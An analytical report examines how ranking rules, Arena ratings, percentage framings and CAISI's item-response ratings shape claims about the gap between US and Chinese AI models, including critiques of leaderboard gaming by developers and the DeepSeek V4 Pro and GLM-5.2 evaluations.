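Besides stability, another reason to prefer one rule over another is that it is harder to rig. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it in first place. They assumed the model would then get full marks on those tasks and the same scores as before on the rest. The table gives the result for the median model.

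| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Large gains on a few tasks can greatly raise a model's average score. But gains on a task stop raising a model's mean win rate once it beats every rival on that task, so a large increase requires improvement on many tasks.

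HELM's main capabilities leaderboard moved in the opposite direction in 2025, from mean win rate to mean score. Its makers objected that win rates depend on which models are compared and can change with small variations in scores. The arguments for both rules are sound, and which is better depends on whether the builder worries more about cheating or instability. For a gap figure, the mean also has the advantage of preserving the size of differences.

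### How much survives on newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. HELM is in maintenance mode, and its *Maintenance Mode Policy* cites a lack of capacity to support research collaborations. Arrow's theorem and the arithmetic of win rates apply to any set of models, but how often rankings reverse in practice depends on the models and tests. Newer evidence on how often this happens is more reassuring about the models' broad order.

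Stanford CRFM, the center behind HELM, published a leaderboard in September 2025 that tests models on very long documents. Its ranking of 11 models had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the general capabilities leaderboard, although the tasks were different. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyzes 16 AI systems on more than 50 benchmarks, most of which test agents on multi-step tasks. A single underlying score accounts for 67.1% of the variation in results across benchmarks. Defenders of composite indices can reasonably argue that if models that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on others, replacing one sensible set of tests with another will seldom change the ranking drastically.

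The single score still leaves a third of the variation between benchmarks unexplained, and it accounts for only 32.0% of the variation across individual tasks. A ranking based on a few selected tasks also matches the full ranking more closely in some fields than in others. The correlation is 0.99 on WideSearch, a test of web research, but 0.75 on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity. Even when two rankings correlate highly across a whole list, entries with similar scores can change places, as in the top ten of the Human Development Index.

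Stanford CRFM's long-document results are detailed enough to check this. For each of the top five models, the next table compares the published mean score with the mean win rate against the ten other models, counting a tie as half a win. Llama 4 Maverick is the only open-weight model among the five.

| Model | Mean score | Place | Mean win rate | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8 | 1st | 92% | 1st |
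| GPT-4.1 mini | 53.0 | 2nd | 65% | 5th |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7 | 3rd | 70% | 3rd |
| Palmyra X5 | 52.5 | 4th | 67% | 4th |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.9 | 5th | 72% | 2nd |

GPT-4.1 ranks first under both rules, but the best open-weight model trails four closed models on mean score and only one on mean win rate. This is mainly because summarization scores range only from 11.0 to 17.6, while scores on one of the question-answering tasks range from 56 to 88, so summarization has little influence on the mean despite its equal weight. Mean win rate gives the two tasks equal influence, which helps Maverick. With only 100 questions per task, the differences in mean score between second and fifth place could easily be due to chance.

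Dropping any one of the five tasks similarly leaves GPT-4.1 with the highest mean score, but second place goes to GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Palmyra X5, depending on which task is dropped. GPT-4.1's lead over Maverick is 6.8 points averaged over all five tasks. It falls to 4.8 points without one of the question-answering tasks and rises to 8.6 without the task of retrieving a passage from a long conversation, so the largest lead is almost twice the smallest.

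## Gaps stated in percent: the Stanford AI Index and scores rescaled to the best model

Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. In March 2026 the top US model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had an Arena rating of 1,503. The top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was 39 points behind at 1,464.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

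Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began in 2023 as a project of the research organization LMSYS. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two models chosen by the site, which hides their names until the visitor votes. The visitor can vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

The ratings come from a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of model A beating model B is

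P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. This is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with a rival model in place of a question. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes as probable as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. Arena originally used the Elo updates familiar from chess, which give recent games more weight. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), it switched because most models, unlike chess players, do not change over time.

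With a lead of 39 points, the formula gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 56% chance of beating Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview in a vote.

### Why a percentage of a rating means nothing

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would not change its predictions. The votes therefore cannot determine where zero should be. Arena sets the level by fixing one model's rating and measuring the others from it. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* fixes Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, at 1,114, though any other number would have fitted the votes equally well.

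| Change to every rating | Claude Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | Lead in percent | Claude's chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| Subtract 1,114 | 389 | 350 | 11.1% | 56% |

The last row shows the ratings Arena would have published if it had set Mixtral's rating to 0, assuming Mixtral was still the fixed model in March 2026. Percent differences between temperatures also depend on where the scale puts zero. 20°C is 100% more than 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, a difference of 36%.

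Even with the zero point settled, the percentage depends on which model's rating you divide by. Dividing the 39 points by Claude's rating gives 2.6% instead of 2.7%. Stanford HAI's report lists the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model as 3.3% in its highlights and 3.4% in the main text. The lead is 49 points in both places, which is 3.3% of the closed model's rating and 3.4% of the open model's.

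The same lead in points is also a smaller percentage when ratings are higher. A 39-point lead is 3.9% over a model rated 1,000 and 2.7% over one rated 1,464, although the leading model's chance of winning a vote is the same in both cases. Converting the leads in two editions of the AI Index into chances of winning avoids this problem. The earlier edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and the January 2024 lead in points comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart of the same data.

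| Date | Edition | US lead in points | Published percentage | US model's chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2025 | 103 | 9.26% | 64% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70% | 53% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The two editions give different leads for February 2025 and different top US models, a Google model in the first and OpenAI's o1 in the second. The 2026 edition uses ratings that Arena has adjusted for writing style, which may explain much of the difference. In the 2026 series, the US lead grew between February 2025 and March 2026 but fluctuated in between, according to the report.

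The gap has narrowed over the long run, whichever unit is used. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a rating of 1,322 and the best Chinese model was below 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). Those ratings give GPT-4 at least an 86% chance of winning a vote between the two, compared with 56% for the leading US model in 2026.

Percentages of ratings are also easy to confuse with percentages of correct answers. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%" from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The 2.7% is a gap in ratings, while the earlier figures are differences in accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval at the end of 2023. The comparable differences a year later were 0.3 percentage points on MMLU and 3.7 on HumanEval.

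### What the votes measure

*Chatbot Arena*, by Arena's founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, calls "human satisfaction" the ultimate metric. Stanford HAI values the ratings because votes capture qualities that tests with fixed answers miss. It also warns that users may not prefer the correct answer, and calls Arena a complementary view rather than an absolute score.

Users' preferences depend partly on presentation. LMSYS (2024) introduced "style control", which estimates how much answer length, headers, bold text and lists affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. After this adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The 2026 AI Index uses adjusted ratings, so its 56% applies to answers of similar length and formatting.

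The size of a lead also depends on what visitors ask. If a question is easy enough for both models to answer well, the vote reflects taste or chance. In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These prompts separate models more sharply, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A small gap on the main leaderboard can therefore mean that two models are equally capable, or that everyday questions do not reveal the difference.

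The ratings for November 22, 2026 suggest that the second explanation matters. Arena (2026) describes the text leaderboard as a ranking for "everyday chat". Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February, still had 1,503 points, and Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502. Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index less than two weeks later. If Arena ratings measured general capability, they would imply that Anthropic had made no progress in nine months.

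### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and Arena's reply

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena's rules favored a few large companies. These companies could test several private variants of a model and publish only the best one's score. The Decoder reported that Meta tested 27 variants between January and March 2025, Google 10 and Amazon 7.

Every measured rating includes some luck, so choosing the highest of several ratings favors the lucky ones. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the score by about 100 points, more than twice the US lead over China.

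Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It added that the effect disappears as new votes come in after release.

A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of this effect. If ten variants are equally good and their measured ratings follow a bell curve, the highest rating will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A 100-point gain would need a standard deviation of about 65 points. Arena's reply cites a model rated 1,069, plus or minus 27, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points if that is the usual 95% interval. Choosing the best of ten would then add about 21 points. But even 11 points would be more than a quarter of a 39-point lead.

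Arena's reply is less convincing when the variants really do differ. Arena argues that any substantial gain has to come from a better model, but "better" on Arena means more popular with voters. Meta first entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customized for human preference. Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The ordinary version did much worse. New votes do not correct for this kind of selection, because voters still prefer the customized style.

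Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena-style data greatly improved a model's results on a related test, Arena-Hard. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), any developer may still test several variants in private. If a model was tested before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also publishes a list of retired models and gives more weight to comparisons that occur less often. These changes address luck and uneven sampling better than they address models designed to please voters.

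Singh and colleagues themselves say that large-scale voting by users can be valuable if done well. The 2026 result means that users preferred the best US model's answers to the best Chinese model's about 56% of the time, counting ties as half and adjusting for style. This figure is useful to someone choosing a chatbot or studying competition for users. It supports the claim that the gap has "effectively closed" in everyday preference, but not in difficult research or software work.

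### Setting the best result to 100

The composite index by Cloutier and colleagues has a clearer zero than Arena's ratings, because a model that gets every question wrong scores 0. Its weak point is the top of the scale, where 100 is the best result of an era. For the first era, they gave equal weight to four tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (exam questions).

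| Model | Access | First-era composite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | Open-weight | 39.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed | 75.7 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Open-weight | 94.1 |

The first pair is 35.8 points apart and the second 1.4. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 the following month. On the second era's tests, which include competition mathematics and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, R1 started 12.1 points behind the closed frontier. The published gap became more than eight times as large within weeks, even though DeepSeek had improved its models. The comparison had switched from GPT-4o to OpenAI's first reasoning models as the closed model, and the new tests measured skills that the old ones hardly covered.

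Cloutier and colleagues' main finding is that the time open models take to catch up with an era's first closed model has halved with each era. This finding depends less on the size of a point, since it only requires knowing when one model passes another on the same tests.

Rescaling to the best result can still change which model is ahead, because it gives more weight to tests on which even the best model does badly. A percentage point is worth 2.5 points after rescaling if the best score is 40%, but only 1.1 if it is 90%. In the invented example of models A and B, the best scores were 90 for knowledge, 80 for mathematics and 40 for software. Setting each of these to 100 gives A an average of 75.0 and B 79.6, so B leads by 4.6 points. A led by 3.3 points on raw scores and by 13.3 after min-max rescaling.

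As with min-max rescaling, adding a model can change the lead. If a new model scored 80 on the software test, the averages would become 70.8 for A and 67.1 for B, so A would now lead by 3.7 points.

### Scores and errors

The same results can look close or far apart depending on whether someone reports success rates or error rates. If one model gets 98% of questions right and another gets 96%, the gap is two percentage points, but the second model makes twice as many errors.

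In the 2026 AI Index, the best US and Chinese scores on MMLU-Pro were 91.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Gemini's score is about 4% higher, but Qwen made nearly 40% more errors. In a composite like Cloutier and colleagues', the gap from 100 is not an error rate, because 100 is the best result rather than a perfect one.

Which description is more useful depends on how much a failure matters. A user who checks every answer may hardly notice the difference between 98% and 96%. But if a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a model that succeeds on 98% of steps will complete the task 36% of the time, and one that succeeds on 96% will complete it 13% of the time. An Elo-style scale like CAISI's also spreads out high scores. On that scale, a rise from 96% to 98% counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, because both roughly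 double the odds of success.

Comparing error counts also magnifies noise, because models near the top make few errors. On a test with 100 questions, scores of 98% and 96% mean two errors and four, a difference that could easily come from chance or a few faulty questions. MMLU-Pro has over 12,000 questions, so the difference between Gemini and Qwen is about 400 answers, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

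## The US government's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8 months behind

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's standards institute NIST, published its evaluation on May 1 and judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about 8 months old. CAISI read DeepSeek's own test results as putting V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The size of the lag therefore depends mostly on whether V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 or falls well short of it. CAISI published its scores for both models, so anyone can check how much the answer depends on the choice of tests and weights.

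### Nine tests in five domains

CAISI's equal weights for the five domains, split evenly among the tests in each, work out as follows for the nine published tests.

| Domain | Test | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| | PortBench | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
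| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **CAISI's rating** | | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts three times as much as any of the mathematics tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges, counts just as much because it is the only cyber test. Together they make up 40% of the total, and they are two of the three tests on which V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by the most.

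CAISI fitted the ratings to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, not only to the results in the table. Most of the other benchmarks are probably older tests, such as Humanity's Last Exam, used to place earlier models on the same scale. They may account for part of their domains' weight in the ratings.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. On tests that require many steps, it gave every model the same simple agent software and the same budget, which was a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. A token is a short piece of text. Tokens the model writes count in full, while tokens it reads count for much less. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, cites this evaluation as an example of good design because it combines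 fixed software and budgets, held-out tasks and cost measurements.

### What a lead of 199 points means

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 3.1 times as high. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. The resulting difference in success rates depends on how hard the task is.

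| Chance that V4 Pro solves the task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Opus 4.6's rating is 199 points above V4 Pro's, which implies that its odds of success on any given task are 3.1 times as high. None of the nine tests shows a difference that large in overall scores. The largest is on ARC-AGI-2, where Opus 4.6's odds are 63 to 37 and V4 Pro's are 46 to 54, a ratio of 2.0. The ratings can still be consistent with the scores, because each test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro solves 95% of the tasks in the easy half of a test and 5% in the hard half, for a score of 50%. Multiplying its odds on every task by 3.1 raises those rates to about 98% and 14%, but the overall score only to 56%. If every task were equally hard and V4 Pro still scored 50%, the same 199-point rating gap would produce a lead of 26 percentage points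 instead of six.

The size of a rating gap therefore depends on how widely the tasks' estimated difficulties are spread. Opus 4.6's weighted average on the nine tests is 7.7 percentage points higher than V4 Pro's. CAISI's statistical model converts that difference into 199 rating points because it estimates that many of the tasks are either very easy or very hard for both AI models.

The margins of error are small by comparison. If the two ratings' errors are independent, the lead is 199 plus or minus about 39 points. But this range covers only chance variation in the results, not how much the lead would change if CAISI had chosen different tests or weights.

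### What the one-parameter model does with the weights

Item response theory can give the impression that the data determine how much each test counts. But the one-parameter version that CAISI uses ranks models by their weighted total of correct answers, and the reason is in how evaluators fit it. They usually look for the values that make the actual results most probable, and at those values a model's estimated ability θ has to satisfy

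Σ wⱼ σ(θ − δⱼ) = Σ wⱼ yⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of task j, δⱼ is its difficulty, and yⱼ is 1 if the model solved it and 0 if not. The right side is the model's weighted number of correct answers. The left side is the number that a model of ability θ would be expected to get. It rises steadily with θ, and it is the same function for every model that took the same tasks, so a higher weighted score always means a higher rating.

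Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, calls this property the "sufficiency of sum scores" and counts it among the strengths of the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model. Once you know how many tasks a model solved, knowing which ones it solved adds nothing to the estimate. This makes the ratings easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it also means that the decision to give abstract reasoning as much weight as mathematics directly affects the ranking.

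The item response model changes the spacing between scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. It uses a two-parameter version, in which tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones. On every benchmark in the study, the ranking by estimated ability had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the ranking by plain score. But on one safety test where 67 of 77 AI models scored above 95%, the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

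GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, but CAISI could still give it a rating of 749, with a wider margin of error (plus or minus 46) than the other models.

It is less certain how well the spacing can be estimated from 35 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark results under 18,000 sets of conditions and compared four common ways of fitting item response models. Psychologists developed the standard tools for tests with many people and few questions, while AI benchmarks have few models and many questions. The methods that can handle very large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and difficulty estimates when there were few AI models or when their abilities were bunched together. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results accurately.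 A simple version is sensible with so few AI models because there is less to estimate.

### The lead recalculated in eight ways

The calculations here are this report's own, not CAISI's, and use only the rounded percentages in CAISI's table. They vary three choices: whether to weight domains or tests equally, whether to include ARC-AGI-2, and whether to average raw percentages or logits. The logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%, so it stretches differences near the top of the scale.

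| Weights | ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro, percentage points | Same, logits | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro, percentage points | Same, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal domains | Included | 7.7 | 0.24 | 20.0 | 1.11 |
| Equal domains | Left out | 5.3 | 0.12 | 16.8 | 1.02 |
| Equal tests | Included | 4.8 | 0.06 | 14.4 | 0.98 |
| Equal tests | Left out | 3.3 | −0.02 | 12.1 | 0.92 |

Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro in seven of the eight versions. In the eighth, V4 Pro leads by so little that unrounded scores could put Opus 4.6 ahead. Opus 4.6 leads in all four versions that use raw percentages, but its largest lead is more than twice its smallest. About 61% of the variance among those four leads comes from the choice of weights, 37% from whether ARC-AGI-2 is included, and the small remainder from the interaction between the two.

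CAISI's version, which weights domains equally and includes ARC-AGI-2, gives the largest lead in every column, so most of the obvious alternatives would shrink the gap. This does not show bias, because there are good reasons to weight domains equally. For example, three mathematics tests that measure nearly the same thing should not count three times as much as one test of hacking.

On an equally weighted average of five well-established public tests (SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests), V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 by 0.4 points. A reader might make a comparison like this from the results in developers' announcements, but it is the least informative of the comparisons because four of the five tests are close to saturation.

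The order of the two models is fairly robust to changes in the domain weights. Opus 4.6 does worst against V4 Pro in mathematics, where it trails by 2.7 points. Under a rule Foster and colleagues developed for country rankings, Opus 4.6 stays ahead on raw percentages as long as each domain has at least 5.2% of the weight. V4 Pro would draw level only if mathematics had nearly four-fifths of the weight.

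GPT-5.5's ranking is even more secure because it scores at least as high as the other two models on all nine tests, so no choice of weights can put either of them ahead. Only the size of its lead over V4 Pro is debatable, ranging from 12 to 20 percentage points.

### Why a perfect score has no logit

Averaging logits makes Opus 4.6's lead look much smaller, largely because of one test, OTIS-AIME-2025, on which V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%. In logits that difference is 1.03, more than the 0.69 for ARC-AGI-2, where the models are 17 percentage points apart. OTIS-AIME-2025 has only 30 problems, so five percentage points is one and a half problems on average.

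GPT-5.5's score of 100% on the same test has no logit, because the logarithm of the odds grows without limit as a score approaches 100%. To average logits, the perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. The table uses 99%. Using 99.9% would raise GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro from 0.98 to 1.24 in the version with nine equally weighted tests. That increase, from an arbitrary choice about one score, is larger than Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro in any version.

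CAISI's method avoids the problem for whole tests because it estimates one ability from all the tasks together. GPT-5.5 failed enough tasks on other tests to keep its rating finite. But the same problem remains for individual tasks. If every model solves a task, its difficulty could be any sufficiently low value, and the task no longer helps distinguish the models.

Neither scale is the only correct one. Costa makes the same point about MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Across the six models in the audit with scores on both tests, differences between models are about the same size on both when measured in logits (a slope of 0.98), but about a third larger on MMLU-Pro when measured in raw percentages (a slope of 1.31). Costa notes that the logit suits scores with a floor and a ceiling, but that this alone does not make it uniquely right. For ranking Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro, raw percentages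 are closer to CAISI's method, because one-parameter IRT ranks models by their weighted share of correct answers.

### Two months, three to six, or eight

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), estimates that the company's development trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", not two. It infers this from standard reasoning benchmarks, on which it reports that V4 Pro beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For work as an agent, it says that V4 Pro beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 in internal tests and approaches Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6.

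The two-month gap is CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores, which support it fairly well. DeepSeek's main table has results for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on 21 tests, and Opus 4.6 is ahead on 13. But V4 Pro's average is one point higher on the 20 tests scored out of 100, because its wins are larger. On SWE-Bench Verified, which both organizations used, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI reported 74% and 79%. DeepSeek used its own agent software with up to 500 steps per task, so at least some of the disagreement about V4 Pro probably comes from the setup rather than the choice of test.

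Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) treats DeepSeek's estimate that it is three to six months behind as an admission, and as broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month US lead. On this reading, the company's estimate and the US government's differ by only a few months. But DeepSeek's estimate refers to reasoning, not hacking or porting software, where CAISI found V4 Pro much weaker.

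The number of months a rating gap represents depends on how fast the frontier was moving at that level. If GPT-5's rating is close to V4 Pro's 800, ratings rose by about 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, or roughly 33 points a month. V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error is then almost a month either way. Ratings rose another 261 points in the roughly two months to GPT-5.5. A 50-point gap would therefore mean one or two months for a model just below Opus 4.6, but less than two weeks for one just below GPT-5.5.

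CAISI's May table omits GPT-5, but CAISI reported GPT-5's scores on four of the same tests in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | GPT-5, December 2025 table | V4 Pro, May 2026 table |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63% | 74% |
| GPQA | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |

V4 Pro did better than GPT-5 on all four tests. CAISI may have changed its prompts or token budgets between the two evaluations, so the margins are uncertain. Still, if the two models are equally capable overall, GPT-5 must do better on other tests, presumably in hacking, porting software or abstract reasoning. "Eight months behind" would then be an average over domains where V4 Pro was ahead of GPT-5 and domains where it was still behind.

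### Objections to CAISI's figure, and its answers

Opus 4.6's lead comes entirely from three tests. Under CAISI's weights, CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench add 7.8 points to the lead, and the other six tests together subtract about 0.1. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) single out these three tests for criticism because CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on V4 Pro and estimated the rest, PortBench is private, and CAISI scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

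An error in V4 Pro's estimated score on CTF-Archive-Diamond cannot explain Opus 4.6's overall lead on its own. V4 Pro would need about 70% on that benchmark, instead of 32%, to match Opus 4.6 overall, and 70% is almost as high as GPT-5.5's score. A smaller error would still affect the size of the gap. If V4 Pro's true score on the benchmark were the same as Opus 4.6's, the overall lead would fall from 7.7 points to 4.9. The scoring of ARC-AGI-2 is a weaker objection, because CAISI averaged over tasks for every model, and it is hard to see why this would favor one of them.

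The objection to private tests is that outsiders cannot check them. In a Hacker News comment, ollin writes that DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro to public tests at the expense of general ability, or the US government may have found that US models do best on tests only it can run. (The comment counts CTF-Archive-Diamond among the private tests, but CAISI describes the CTF-Archive benchmark as public.) CAISI uses private tasks to avoid contamination, which happens when a model is trained on the test questions. It describes two of its nine tests, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, as held-out and uncontaminated, though outside companies may have seen some of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks during testing. The ARC Prize Foundation created ARC-AGI-2, so the US government is not the only judge of it.

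CAISI has two further answers to the charge of cherry-picking its tests: it committed to the whole set before seeing the results, and the rating includes the tests on which V4 Pro did well. One CAISI chart, shown next to a chart of tests that DeepSeek chose, includes only tests on which V4 Pro trails, but the eight-month figure does not come from that chart. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty installation. The match is good evidence that the model itself was running properly, but it is little evidence of how well the agent software suited V4 Pro, because GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions.

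Brand and Lambert also criticize that software. CAISI's agent gives a model a command line and a fixed token budget, whereas developers train their models to work inside much richer programs such as Claude Code. They write that tests of this kind suggest models cannot yet port an application to another programming language, even though the developers of the software tool Bun had just done so with a million lines of changes. They would let each model use its preferred software and prompts. This would probably raise all the scores, but it is unclear whether the gap would shrink or grow. Brand thinks that open models are close to closed ones, while Lambert thinks that the closed models are further ahead.

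Another reason for caution is that CAISI is part of a government that has been open about its interest in the result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarks that the center "likely has its own political agenda". When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it made clear "that American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes the center as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI.

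The US government has an interest in the result, but that isn't evidence that CAISI made an error. CAISI also called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. National interest is more likely to affect the choice of domains than the scores. A security agency has good reason to give hacking a fifth of the weight, but a Chinese evaluator might give the same weight to Chinese-language office work instead. DeepSeek had human judges compare V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on 30 such tasks without knowing which model was which, and V4 Pro won or tied 63% of the comparisons.

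The Decoder also disputes the impression from CAISI's chart that the gap is widening, citing the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. The two claims are partly about different units. If the frontier speeds up, a group that stays eight months behind will fall further behind in points. An eight-month lag is about 260 points when the frontier gains 33 points a month, and 400 when it gains 50.

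### The GLM-5.2 assessment in July

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese open-weight model, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, which implies a lag of about six months. The difference between this lag and the eight months reported for V4 Pro does not by itself show that Chinese developers had made up two months.

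But CAISI's results show little sign of such a jump on the eight tests with scores for both Chinese models. GLM-5.2 beats V4 Pro by 7.3 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is partly estimated. On average, GLM-5.2 is 0.2 points behind in software, 1.0 ahead in science and 0.9 ahead in mathematics. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai and says that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it, which is several times the difference between the two models.

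CAISI had also changed the set of tests. The July table omits ARC-AGI-2 and the abstract reasoning domain, and adds ExploitBench, a second hacking test. CAISI fitted the new overall ratings to 15 benchmarks instead of 16. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most on ARC-AGI-2, so leaving that test out would probably have shortened V4 Pro's lag too. Some or all of the two months could come from this change. A fair comparison would need V4 Pro's rating and the date of its closest US match, both under the July method.

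Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, both newer than Opus 4.6. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored about 42% and Opus 4.6 about 60%. As with V4 Pro, the developer relied on standard public tests and CAISI on a private one. CAISI rated hacking ability separately and put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, so the lag in that domain was shorter than the overall lag.

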